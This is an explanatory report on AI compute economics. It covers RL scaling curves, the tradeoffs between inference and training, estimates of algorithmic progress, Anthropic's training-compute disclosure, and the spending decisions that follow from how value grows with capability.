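In RL for mathematics or coding, a model writes several answers to each problem and a program marks each one 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the better-than-average answers more likely and the others less likely. If 4 of 16 answers are right, the average mark is 0.25, so a right answer counts as +0.75 and a wrong one as −0.25. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every mark equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. RL therefore works best on problems that a model solves some of the time, and progress slows as those run out.

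OpenAI released the first well-known reinforcement learning (RL) scaling curves with o1 in September 2024. Two charts plotted o1's accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition against compute on a logarithmic axis. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) estimates that each chart covers about a hundredfold range of compute. Over that range, accuracy rose from about 33% to 66% with more RL compute, and from about 20% to 80% with more inference compute.

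Seven months later, OpenAI (2025) announced that it had increased both training compute and the amount of reasoning another tenfold for o3 and still saw clear gains. A chart from the o3 launch showed RL training compute for o1 and o3 on the same axis. By Ord's reading, accuracy on a version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88% over a ten-thousandfold increase in RL compute, or 15 to 16 points for each tenfold increase. OpenAI left absolute amounts of compute off the o1 charts, so outsiders can see the rate of improvement but not how much compute OpenAI used.

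### Curves with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, ran the first large public study of such curves. It took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, most of them on a model with 8 billion parameters learning mathematics. They measured the share of 1,000 held-out problems that the model solved and fitted an S-curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (M/C)^B)

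R is the share solved after C units of RL compute, R₀ is the share at the start, and A is the ceiling. M is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In one set of comparisons, the team's recommended recipe had a B of about 2. At that value, a run makes 20% of its eventual gain by half of M, 80% by twice M and 99% by ten times M, so another tenfold increase in compute would add only about 1% of the gain.

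Computing the model's last layer with higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% in one comparison, because the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them had been calculating slightly different probabilities. A better loss function, a larger model, longer answers and larger batches of problems also raised it. Longer answers and larger batches slowed early progress, so a developer who compared methods only on short runs would have rejected them.

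Other choices mostly changed how quickly a run approached its ceiling. These included how the team averaged and rescaled the rewards, the order of the problems, and generating answers on some chips while training on others. But the choices don't divide neatly into those that change the ceiling and those that change the speed. When the team removed one improvement at a time from the finished recipe, most versions reached similar ceilings, and even the precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model.

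The team's largest run used 100,000 GPU-hours and closely followed a forecast fitted to the first 50,000. Such a forecast can help a developer decide whether to continue a run, but this result tests the formula over only one doubling of compute. The held-out problems also came from the same collection as the training problems, so a good forecast for them is weaker evidence about new kinds of work.

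OpenAI's curve stayed fairly straight over a ten-thousandfold range of compute, whereas an S-curve with a B of 2 completes most of its rise within a fourfold range. This may be because a company can keep changing the problems, the methods and the length of answers, each time moving to a run with a higher ceiling. If so, continued progress depends on suitable new problems as well as compute.

### Later studies of RL

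It is hard to tell early in a run whether a ceiling is near. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted an S-curve and a straight line in the logarithm of compute to two runs of 200 steps each, and the two fits were often nearly indistinguishable. They then continued the runs to 350 steps, which nearly doubled the compute. The run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line. The run trained on both mathematics and coding began to flatten, so the straight line overestimated its performance. Forecasts for mathematics were reliable in both runs, but forecasts for coding and planning were less reliable.

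Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports logarithmic gains over thousands of RL steps. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) shows logarithmic gains on training problems and smooth improvement on tasks the model had not seen. But Meta's charts measure training in steps, and a step takes more compute when the model writes longer answers. If answer length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of the steps, so a hundredfold increase in compute allows only ten times as many steps. A curve that rises 10 points for each tenfold increase in steps would then rise only 5 points for each tenfold increase in compute.

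The returns to RL also depend on pretraining. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this in chess, where they could afford to vary both. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible lines of play, and then used RL on puzzles. Their results from 36 combinations of pretraining and RL fit this law:

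share solved = f(pretraining loss) + g × log₁₀(RL compute/reference compute)

Here f is a curve that rises as pretraining loss falls, and g is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. Models pretrained on more games started RL at a higher level and also had a larger g, so they improved faster. According to the fitted law, the best share of total compute to spend on RL rises with the budget, from about 20% for a model of 50 million parameters to 28% for one of 680 million.

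Chess puzzles are a narrow domain, and the largest of these models is tiny by commercial standards. But Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics, where versions with more pretraining reached higher scores and improved faster under RL. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* also reports that lower pretraining loss led to better results after RL at Cursor, a company that makes coding tools. A developer that expands RL on an old base model therefore gains less than it could by using a better one.

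### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

A user can spend more inference compute by letting a model reason for longer or by asking it to try again. For longer reasoning, the slope in OpenAI's o1 chart seems fairly typical. Ord finds that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet also went from about 20% to 80% on AIME with a hundredfold increase in inference compute, and that several OpenAI models followed a similar slope on ARC-AGI-1's visual puzzles. Other combinations of model and test level off below 80%.

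The number of tokens needed to reach a given score can fall quickly. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two models on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. The token count fell almost ninefold, but the cost fell only about threefold because GPT-5.2 cost more per token. A chart with tokens on the horizontal axis can therefore overstate how much cheaper a result has become.

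Training can also teach a model to reason more briefly. During RL, Meta penalised Muse Spark for long reasoning. On AIME, the model first improved by thinking for longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and then improved further by lengthening its reasoning again. For hard questions, Meta runs several agents in parallel, which uses more compute without making the user wait much longer. With this method, Muse Spark scored 58% on Humanity's Last Exam.

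Repeated attempts are most useful when there is a way to identify a correct answer, such as running tests on code. Researchers usually report pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@k overstates the benefit to a user who can't tell which attempt is correct.

### Why repeated attempts produce a power law

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that it fails k times in a row is

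(1 − p)^k ≈ e^(−pk)

If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of failing all k attempts is (1 − p)^k, or about e^(−pk) when p is small. The chance of failure on any single problem therefore falls exponentially with k. Across a whole benchmark, however, the share of unsolved problems often falls only as a power of k. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains the difference by the number of very hard problems, for which p is close to zero.

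To find the unsolved share, we average e^(−pk) over all the problems. Suppose that near p = 0 the density of problems with success rate p is c p^(b−1), where b and c are constants. Then the average for large k is

∫ c p^(b−1) e^(−pk) dp = c Γ(b) k^(−b)

Substituting u = pk moves every k outside the integral and gives the right-hand side, where Γ(b) is a constant that depends only on b. The unsolved share therefore falls as k^(−b). As in the theory that traces pretraining loss to rare skills, a long tail of hard cases makes the combined curve fall slowly even though each individual curve falls fast.

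The table compares two invented benchmarks on which a model solves a third of the problems on the first attempt. In the first, every problem has a success rate of one third. In the second, the rates are spread between 0 and 1 with b = 0.5, so 10% of problems have a success rate below 1%.

| Attempts | Unsolved if all problems are equally hard | Unsolved if difficulty varies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% |
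| 10 | 1.7% | 27% |
| 100 | almost 0 | 8.8% |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | 2.8% |

On the second benchmark, each further tenfold increase in attempts removes about two thirds of the remaining failures. The model solves the easy problems early, and most of the problems still unsolved after 100 attempts have a success rate below 1% per attempt.

The paper tested this explanation with a family of small open models on 128 mathematics problems, and with leading systems on 159 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. The success rates had the long tail that a power law requires, except in one version of Llama 3. Its average did not follow a power law, which also supports the explanation.

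The same tail determines whether RL reduces the benefit of repeated attempts. Cheng and colleagues point out that pass@k depends mainly on problems with a success rate near 1/k. RL can raise a model's average while making some rare but correct approaches even rarer. In their experiments, RL most often raised the score for one attempt and lowered it for 1,024, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning task where the base model rarely succeeded, RL raised the score from 3.8% to 9.9% for one attempt and from 34% to 51% for 1,024. Adding the gains from RL and repeated attempts as if they were independent can therefore overestimate or underestimate the combined gain.

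### Ord's comparison of RL and inference

Ord argues that RL is a very inefficient use of compute. In the o1 charts, accuracy rose by 60 points with a hundredfold increase in inference compute, but by only about 33 points with the same increase in RL compute. Since the RL slope is about half as steep, gaining 60 points would take four tenfold increases instead of two, or about 10,000 times the RL compute. Ord checks this against o3, which had about ten times o1's RL compute and matched o1 with a third of the tokens, and against GPT-5, which had a similar advantage over o3.

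The figure of 10,000 is rounded. The same calculation gives about 4,000 to 11,000, depending on which chart we use and whether we measure accuracy in percentage points or log-odds. RL compares badly with inference at either end of that range.

Ord then extends the comparison to pretraining, counting each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 as a hundredfold increase in compute. According to two earlier estimates that he cites, matching one such step takes about 1,000 times as much inference compute. RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, so matching the step takes about 1,000,000 times as much RL compute. One reason RL needs so much more compute is that a right-or-wrong reward gives the model at most one bit of information, even if it wrote 10,000 tokens, whereas in pretraining the model learns from every token.

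RL nevertheless produced gains for little additional compute at first, because companies started with so little of it. In Ord's example, increasing RL from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute raises total training compute only from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining amount. Once RL equals pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. In late 2025, Ord expected 10 or 100 times more RL to bring another jump or two in reasoning, after which further gains would require much more total compute.

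Epoch AI agrees that inference is often more efficient than RL for tasks a model can already solve, but thinks Ord's evidence is too thin to support a firm figure. The charts have few data points, and better methods can change the slope. In the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the recommended recipe had more than twice the slope of an older one. If OpenAI's slope doubled, RL would need 100 times more compute to produce the gain in Ord's example, the same increase that inference needs. But those experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3, so they don't show that the slope has changed at the largest companies.

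Epoch AI also objects that inference costs do not stay high, because the price of a given level of performance has fallen roughly five- to tenfold a year. It adds that RL makes possible some tasks that the earlier model could not do with any amount of inference. Ord's exchange rate does not apply to those tasks. His estimate is best read as describing how OpenAI's early reasoning models improved on problems they could already sometimes solve.

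### How developers divide training compute

RL's share of training compute has grown quickly from a small base. Khatri and colleagues put the RL used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the pretraining compute. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reports that xAI used ten times as much RL compute for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. A chart from Grok 4's launch in July 2025 suggested that the model's RL used roughly as much compute as its pretraining. In November 2025, Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point.

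Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* says that the company increased RL twentyfold on the same base model, and that post-training used more compute than pretraining. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) reports that Cursor's own training accounted for 85% of the total compute behind Composer 2.5, released in May 2026. The other 15% went into the open model it started from, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor did not have to pay for that pretraining, so its split is a poor guide to how a company that pays for both should divide its compute.

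The same number of operations also costs more in RL than in pretraining. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that chips reach 15–35% of their peak speed in pretraining but only 5–20% in RL, because RL requires the model to generate answers, which uses the chips less efficiently. At the middle of both ranges, each operation costs twice as much in RL. A company that divided its operations equally between pretraining and RL would then spend two thirds of the money on RL.

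### Paying once or at every use

Whether more training or more inference is the cheaper way to achieve a given gain depends on how often people use the model. Suppose pretraining cost $1 billion and the developer has spent $10 million on RL. A 4,000-token answer costs 1 cent at $2.50 per million output tokens, the standard price Handy AI gives for Composer 2.5. Ord estimates that a tenfold increase in RL improves the model about as much as letting it do three times as much reasoning. Tripling the reasoning would add 2 cents to every answer. The table shows how many answers the model must give before more RL becomes cheaper, assuming that RL doesn't change the length of answers.

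| RL spending | Extra training cost | Total training cost multiplied by | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million to $100 million | $90 million | 1.09 | 4.5 billion |
| $100 million to $1 billion | $900 million | 1.8 | 45 billion |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | $9 billion | 5.5 | 450 billion |

If the model gives 100 billion answers before a successor replaces it, tripling the reasoning costs $2 billion. The first two tenfold increases in RL cost less than that, but the third costs $9 billion. If better methods doubled the slope, a tenfold increase in RL would match a tenfold increase in reasoning, which costs 9 extra cents per answer, and the third increase would break even at 100 billion answers.

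At that stage, the developer would do better to return to pretraining. On the estimates Ord cites, a tenfold increase in pretraining improves performance about as much as a 32-fold increase in reasoning, which would raise the cost of an answer from 1 cent to 32 cents. Even if the larger model cost three times as much per token, it would save 29 cents per answer, so spending the $9 billion on pretraining would pay off after a little over 30 billion answers. OpenAI's return to pretraining fits this pattern, since it came after the company had built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis.

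Users can buy extra inference for only the questions that need it, an advantage the table leaves out. If 1% of the 100 billion answers need three times the reasoning, the extra cost is $20 million, less than the cost of even the first increase in RL. For a single valuable problem, such as an important proof, a hundredfold increase in reasoning may cost a few dollars or a few thousand, while training a better model just for that problem would make no sense.

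Heavy use of a model also strengthens the case for making it small and training it on more text than is efficient for training alone. Microsoft AI trained the base model of MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens, about 860 for each parameter the model uses at a time. The company's experiments on model design usually used 100 to 200 tokens per parameter, which it considers close to the most efficient ratio for training.

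## How much progress came from better methods instead of more compute

A developer can get a better model from the same compute by improving the network's design, the training procedure or the training text. Researchers call this algorithmic progress. The more it contributed to past improvement, the less investors can credit to the compute they paid for. On current estimates, better methods account for between a third and three quarters of past improvement. But some of the most valuable methods help only in large training runs, and finding new methods also takes compute, so the two sources of progress are hard to separate.

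### Splitting progress in two

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by fixing a score and tracking how much training compute developers need to reach it. If they need 10²⁴ FLOP one year and a quarter of that the next, efficiency has grown fourfold. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a base year. If capability grows with the logarithm of effective compute, then

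capability = a + b ln(C × efficiency) = a + b ln C + b ln(efficiency)

The logarithm turns the product of compute and efficiency into a sum, so a year's progress can be split into a part from compute and a part from methods. Suppose compute quadruples each year and efficiency triples. Since ln 4 is 1.39 and ln 3 is 1.10, compute contributes 56% of the progress and methods contribute 44%. If a developer stopped increasing compute but methods kept improving at the same rate, capability would rise 44% as fast as before.

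This split also determines how much we should expect from the next increase in compute. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. The table divides those points between compute that quadruples each year and methods that improve at various rates.

| Annual growth in efficiency | Points a year from compute | Points a year from methods | Points from a tenfold increase in compute |
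|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | 0 | 23 |
| 2-fold | 9.3 | 4.7 | 16 |
| 3-fold | 7.8 | 6.2 | 13 |
| 10-fold | 5.3 | 8.7 | 9 |
| 50-fold | 3.7 | 10.3 | 6 |

The first row shows the result of a regression of scores on compute that ignores improvements in methods. The faster methods have been improving, the less a tenfold increase in compute raises scores by itself.

The same separation works for loss. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, considers a developer that spends the same physical resources every year while efficiency doubles β times a year. The share of reducible loss left after t years is

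(1 + (2^(βt) − 1)/(β ln 2))^(−k)

With the corrected Chinchilla exponent of 0.178, 40% of the reducible loss would remain after five years if efficiency doubled every eight months, compared with 73% if efficiency didn't improve. Lu counts gains from chips and software systems as efficiency, as well as gains from training methods, and the formula adds up every year's compute as if it all went into one continuous training run. Lu argues about what sustained progress requires and offers no new measurements of how fast efficiency grows.

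### Estimates of the annual rate

In the best-known early estimate, published in 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues used data on hundreds of language models to estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. That is nearly a threefold gain in efficiency each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, compares this with two similar figures. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that the gain was about fourfold a year, and an analysis of falling prices for open models gave about threefold.

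Other recent estimates are higher. A 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues gives 6-fold, 10-fold or 20-fold a year, depending on the statistical approach. In the February 2026 Epoch AI essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho reviews the evidence and estimates about 10-fold a year including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

The range is wide because there are few models to compare, and developers often keep their training compute secret. One approach is to find models with similar capabilities and measure how quickly the compute used to train them falls. Ho gives an example where this leads to an absurd estimate. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 244 million in a year.

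The alternative is to fit one formula to compute, capability and release date together. Ho's 2024 paper did this, but it assumed that all companies had equally good methods at any given time. That assumption is false, which matters if companies with better methods also buy more compute. Ho acknowledges an argument by the researcher Parker Whitfill that methods may have improved up to nine times more slowly than the paper estimated.

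Distillation also inflates the estimates, which leave out the compute used to train the teacher model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute, an apparent gain of more than thirtyfold. Distillation saves compute for a company that is catching up, but a company at the frontier has no better model to learn from, so the higher estimates may describe progress among followers better than progress at the frontier.

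### Methods that help more at larger scale

A single annual rate assumes that a new method helps small and large training runs equally. In November 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They began with ablations, undoing one improvement at a time and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. In a small transformer, most improvements made training less than twice as efficient. Combining them with the switch from LSTMs, the networks researchers commonly used for text before transformers, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap.

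Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the methods they tested, plus a generous allowance for those they hadn't, improved efficiency less than 100-fold in total. Ho's 2024 estimate implies about 22,000-fold over roughly a decade. To look for the missing gains, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, up to 29 million parameters. Loss fell faster with added compute for the transformers, so the gap between the two widened.

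The algebra shows why a difference in exponents has this effect. Suppose reducible loss is A C^(−j) for the old network and B C^(−k) for the new one. To match the new network at compute C, the old one needs compute C′, where A C′^(−j) = B C^(−k). Solving for C′ and dividing by C gives

efficiency gain = (A/B)^(1/j) × C^(k/j − 1)

The gain is the same at every scale if the two networks have equal exponents, and it grows as a power of compute if the new network has the larger exponent. In the experiments, the transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at an easy loss target and 29-fold at a harder one.

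The table shows what these results imply at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the paper's compute level for 2023. Because the gains multiply, the shares are shares of the logarithm of the total gain.

| Change in method | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers sized by Kaplan's 2020 rule | 352-fold | 72% |
| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6-fold | 12% |
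| All together | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

Changes whose benefit grows with scale therefore account for 88% of the total. Of the two in the table, switching to transformers helps more at larger scales because transformers have a better scaling exponent. Replacing Kaplan's rule also helps more at larger scales, because the rule wastes little compute in small runs and more in large ones.

Any single rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on the method chosen as the baseline. Suppose developers invent nothing new and only increase the compute they use on one modern design, a transformer with mixture of experts (which uses only some of its parameters for each token). Its efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer.

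The formula for effective compute then no longer splits neatly. If efficiency itself grows as C^s, then

capability = a + b ln(C × C^s) = a + b(1 + s) ln C

The paper assumes that compute grows 4.1-fold a year, so an apparent gain of 63% a year implies that s is about 0.35. About a quarter of the growth in effective compute would then look like algorithmic progress, but that portion would stop when compute stopped growing.

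The 88% figure relies on extrapolation, because the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, five orders of magnitude below the level in the table. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the total when the difference in exponents is 25% larger or smaller, but nobody knows whether the exponents stay constant across those five orders of magnitude. The switch to transformers began in 2017, so the result is more informative about the past decade than about progress since GPT-4.

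### Better training text

Better training text may be the largest source of recent gains, but Gundlach and colleagues did not run experiments on it. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued from experience that much of what forecasters credit to algorithms comes from better data. Patel and Han (2026) tested this idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a typical open training recipe and a public text collection. They then trained models on combinations of recipe and text and compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

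At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer text alone improved efficiency 12-fold, and the newer recipes alone improved it 3.7-fold. Changing both at once produced a measured gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. That is less than the 44-fold gain from multiplying the separate improvements, so these gains also overlap.

Text selection may matter less for the largest models, which can learn from text of mixed quality and need a lot of it. Most of the collections were selected from the same web crawl, so progress from better selection draws on a limited supply of text. Patel and Han add that much research on model design was meant to keep long runs on huge clusters from failing, rather than to save compute. That research made larger compute budgets usable, a benefit that small experiments can't measure.

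Ho thinks better data and scale-dependent methods both contributed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain each year would make the later model's training about a million times as efficient. Their designs don't look different enough to explain that. Ho also observes that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute. Better data can explain this more easily than scale-dependent methods, since those methods produce larger gains only as compute grows.

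### The compute behind Claude models

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that people generally overestimate the compute used to train Claude. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, some of them far less, and that these included some models that advanced the frontier. This disclosure is the best evidence outsiders have so far on the size of Anthropic's training runs. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, Anthropic clarified that the 10²⁶ figure includes reinforcement learning.

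A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is only five times Ord's figure for GPT-4. If compute had quadrupled every year since GPT-4, the largest runs would have passed 10²⁷ FLOP by 2026. Suppose a model was trained with 10²⁶ FLOP three years after GPT-4. On a logarithmic scale, the added compute would account for about a third of the growth in effective compute if efficiency had tripled each year, and about a fifth if efficiency had grown tenfold each year.

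The claim covers most Claude models, but the LessWrong commenter Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more compute. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as Nesov supposes, compute's share of the progress rises to 45% or 28%. Methods contribute more than half in all four cases, but how much more depends on the assumed rate.

Kaplan, in the article that disclosed Anthropic's loss curve, concludes that total training compute is now a much worse guide to capability than pretraining loss. 机器之心 reports that he attributes recent gains mainly to algorithmic progress. As AI makes research more productive, he thinks a company could stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP, even if it put no limit on its pace. But he adds that compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI development, because experiments,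 synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. A developer's total spending on compute can therefore keep growing even if its individual runs stay small.

These figures may not describe the rest of the industry. IT之家 reports that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors but acknowledges that it can't see their training data. A statement that most models fall below a ceiling also doesn't show how compute changed from one model to the next, so it can't replace an estimate of algorithmic progress.

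California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10²⁶ FLOP as a threshold for frontier models. A law that relies only on this threshold can miss some of the most capable models. Anthropic has recommended a lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP since June 2026, but if efficiency grows 3 to 10 times a year, one to two years of progress would cancel out that tenfold reduction.

### Whether methods replace compute

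Anthropic's disclosure could mean that good methods substitute for compute, which would let a company with clever researchers spend less. It could also mean that Anthropic moved its spending from final training runs to the experiments that produce good methods. The effect of slowing investment would be very different in each case.

Suppose a company's compute for training and experiments grows fourfold a year, efficiency grows tenfold, and the ECI rises by 14 points. The company then slows its compute growth to twofold a year. If methods improve regardless of compute, the ECI still rises by 11.4 points a year. If efficiency is instead a fixed power of the compute spent on experiments, its growth eventually slows to 3.2-fold a year. Compute and efficiency then both grow half as fast on a logarithmic scale, so the ECI rises by only 7 points a year.

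There is good evidence that experiments matter for finding better methods. Epoch AI has estimated that companies spend less than half of their research and development compute budgets on final training runs. Chinchilla's rule for dividing compute between model size and training data came from more than 400 training runs. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, on ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Researchers can identify those ideas only by running larger tests. Reasoning training would probably have been wasted on a model as weak as GPT-2.

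Large gains have come without much larger pretraining runs, which suggests that better methods can substitute for compute. For example, nostalgebraist attributes speed-ups at OpenAI and Anthropic to reinforcement learning. But developing that method also took experiments, which use compute. The number of researchers, their experiment budgets and their use of AI tools have grown together, so a trend over time can't show which of them produced the better methods.

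AI may make progress in methods less dependent on the size of training runs. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow. One early sign of such help is an analysis of OpenAI's coding tool Codex, listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. It found that the share of working days on which contributors merged very demanding code rose from about 2% to 8% in a year. But AI that does research also needs compute, so replacing human labour with it moves part of the research cost into inference.

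*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) proposes a fairly simple test of how much new methods depend on larger training runs. The result could help judge whether AI systems could rapidly improve themselves without more hardware. In an example with invented numbers, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, the apparent efficiency gain is 3.3-fold. The company then uses the 2026 methods to train a smaller model with only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that one, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold, and the rest of the 3.3-fold gain depended on the larger run.

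Davidson expects the difference to be small, because companies probably compare models only months apart, and compute grows little in that time. This is compatible with the MIT result, which covers a decade of enormous growth in compute. With an s of 0.35, a threefold increase in compute would inflate the measured gain by a factor of about 1.5, so a measured gain of 3.3-fold would fall to 2.3-fold after correction. Most of the gain would remain, even with a value of s that is probably too high for two recent transformers because it comes from a comparison with LSTMs.

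Passing this test would still leave open how much better methods depend on compute, because the 2026 methods would have come from a year of experiments. To measure that dependence, a company would have to hold its experiment budget steady while its research staff grew, and repeat Davidson's comparison each year. Outsiders could also compare companies with similar staff but very different experiment budgets. If a company with a tenth of the budget found improvements just as quickly, better methods would be a substitute for compute. If it found them more slowly, roughly in proportion to its budget, investors should count experiments as part of the cost of each gain, even when the final training run is small.

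## When slowing gains still justify more spending

A developer who knows how much a model will improve with the next tenfold increase in compute still has to decide whether the improvement is worth the price. That depends on how fast value rises with capability. If every point of capability is worth the same, the best budget stays the same however cheap compute becomes. Spending should keep growing only if points of capability become more valuable, either because more people use AI or because each further point is worth more than the last.

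### When every point is worth the same

Suppose capability equals b ln C, as in Altman's logarithm. Each unit of compute costs c, and each point of capability brings the developer v. Profit is then

profit = vb ln C − cC

One more unit of compute brings in vb/C and costs c. Buying more pays until the two are equal, which happens when

cC = vb

Suppose a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points of capability, and each point is worth $10 a year to each of 100 million users. If the model lasts a year, a point is worth $1 billion. Each doubling of compute adds about 3 points, worth $3 billion. Going from $2 billion to $4 billion is therefore worthwhile because it costs only $2 billion more, but going from $4 billion to $8 billion costs $4 billion more and is not. The best budget is $4.34 billion (10/ln 10 × $1 billion), the point at which another dollar of spending adds just a dollar of value.

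The best budget, vb, does not depend on the price of compute. If the price halves, the developer still spends $4.34 billion but buys twice as much compute and gains 3 more points. Twice as many users, however, would double the best budget. With a constant budget, capability rises only as fast as compute gets cheaper or methods improve. This is the situation behind Lu's argument that continued scaling needs repeated doublings of efficiency.

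Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reasoned along these lines in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In his simplified example, a company buys $100 billion of compute a year and uses half of it for training. Moving another $20 billion into training would multiply training compute by 1.4, which adds only 15% as much capability as a tenfold increase would. Amodei thought the money might be better spent on serving customers or hiring engineers, and concluded that companies will put a moderate share of their compute into training, neither 5% nor 95%. The logarithm does imply a stopping point, but not necessarily one near half, because the best training budget is vb, which could be a small or a large part of what the company earns.

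### When value grows exponentially with capability

A more capable model may be worth disproportionately more. Let value be V e^(g × capability), where g is the rate at which value grows with each point. Substituting b ln C for capability gives

value = V C^(gb)

A tenfold increase in compute now multiplies value by 10^(gb), which is 3.2 if gb is 0.5, 10 if it is 1, and 16 if it is 1.2. Because ten times the compute costs ten times as much, returns diminish if gb is below 1 and increase if it is above 1.

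The table shows profit at a price of $1 billion per unit of compute. The linear column adds a starting value of $4 billion to the earlier example. V is $4 billion when gb is 0.5 and $0.5 billion when gb is 1.2.

| Spending | Profit, value linear in capability | Profit, gb = 0.5 | Profit, gb = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $3.0 billion | $3.0 billion | −$0.5 billion |
| $4 billion | $6.0 billion | $4.0 billion | −$1.4 billion |
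| $16 billion | $0.0 billion | $0.0 billion | −$2.1 billion |
| $64 billion | −$41.9 billion | −$32.0 billion | $9.5 billion |
| $256 billion | −$227.9 billion | −$192.0 billion | $132.0 billion |

With gb at 1.2, the developer loses money on any budget below $32 billion. Beyond that, profit keeps growing with the budget, so there is no best amount to spend. Any limit has to come from outside constraints, such as the supply of chips, electricity or credit. Losses that grow with each model could therefore mean either that the developer has passed the best budget or that it hasn't yet reached the size at which it becomes profitable.

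When gb is below 1, profit peaks at

cC = gb × value

so the developer should spend a share gb of the model's value on compute. Cheaper compute now raises total spending as well as the amount bought.

| How value grows | Halving the price multiplies compute by | Halving the price multiplies spending by |
|---|---|---|
| Linear in capability | 2 | 1 |
| gb = 0.25 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| gb = 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
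| gb = 0.8 | 32 | 16 |

It is hard to estimate how large gb is in practice. If methods triple in efficiency each year, a tenfold increase in compute adds about 13 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and gb reaches 1 only if each point raises value by 19%. If methods improve 50-fold a year, the same increase in compute adds 6 points, and each point would have to raise value by 47% for gb to reach 1.

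Two experiments have measured something close to gb. Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, had 300 professional translators work with one of 13 language models or with none. A tenfold increase in the model's training compute raised their earnings per minute by 16.1%, an exponent of 0.065. Merali (2025), in a second paper titled *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers tasks averaging about 26 minutes. A tenfold increase in compute cut the time by 6.3%, an exponent of about 0.03. Having any model at all had a much larger effect, raising base earnings per minute by 81%.

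These exponents are far below 1, but they describe people using a chatbot on short tasks. In the second experiment, the quality of work that models produced alone improved as compute grew, but the quality of work by people using them did not. The people may have settled for work that was good enough. If so, the value of a model that does the whole job could rise faster with compute.

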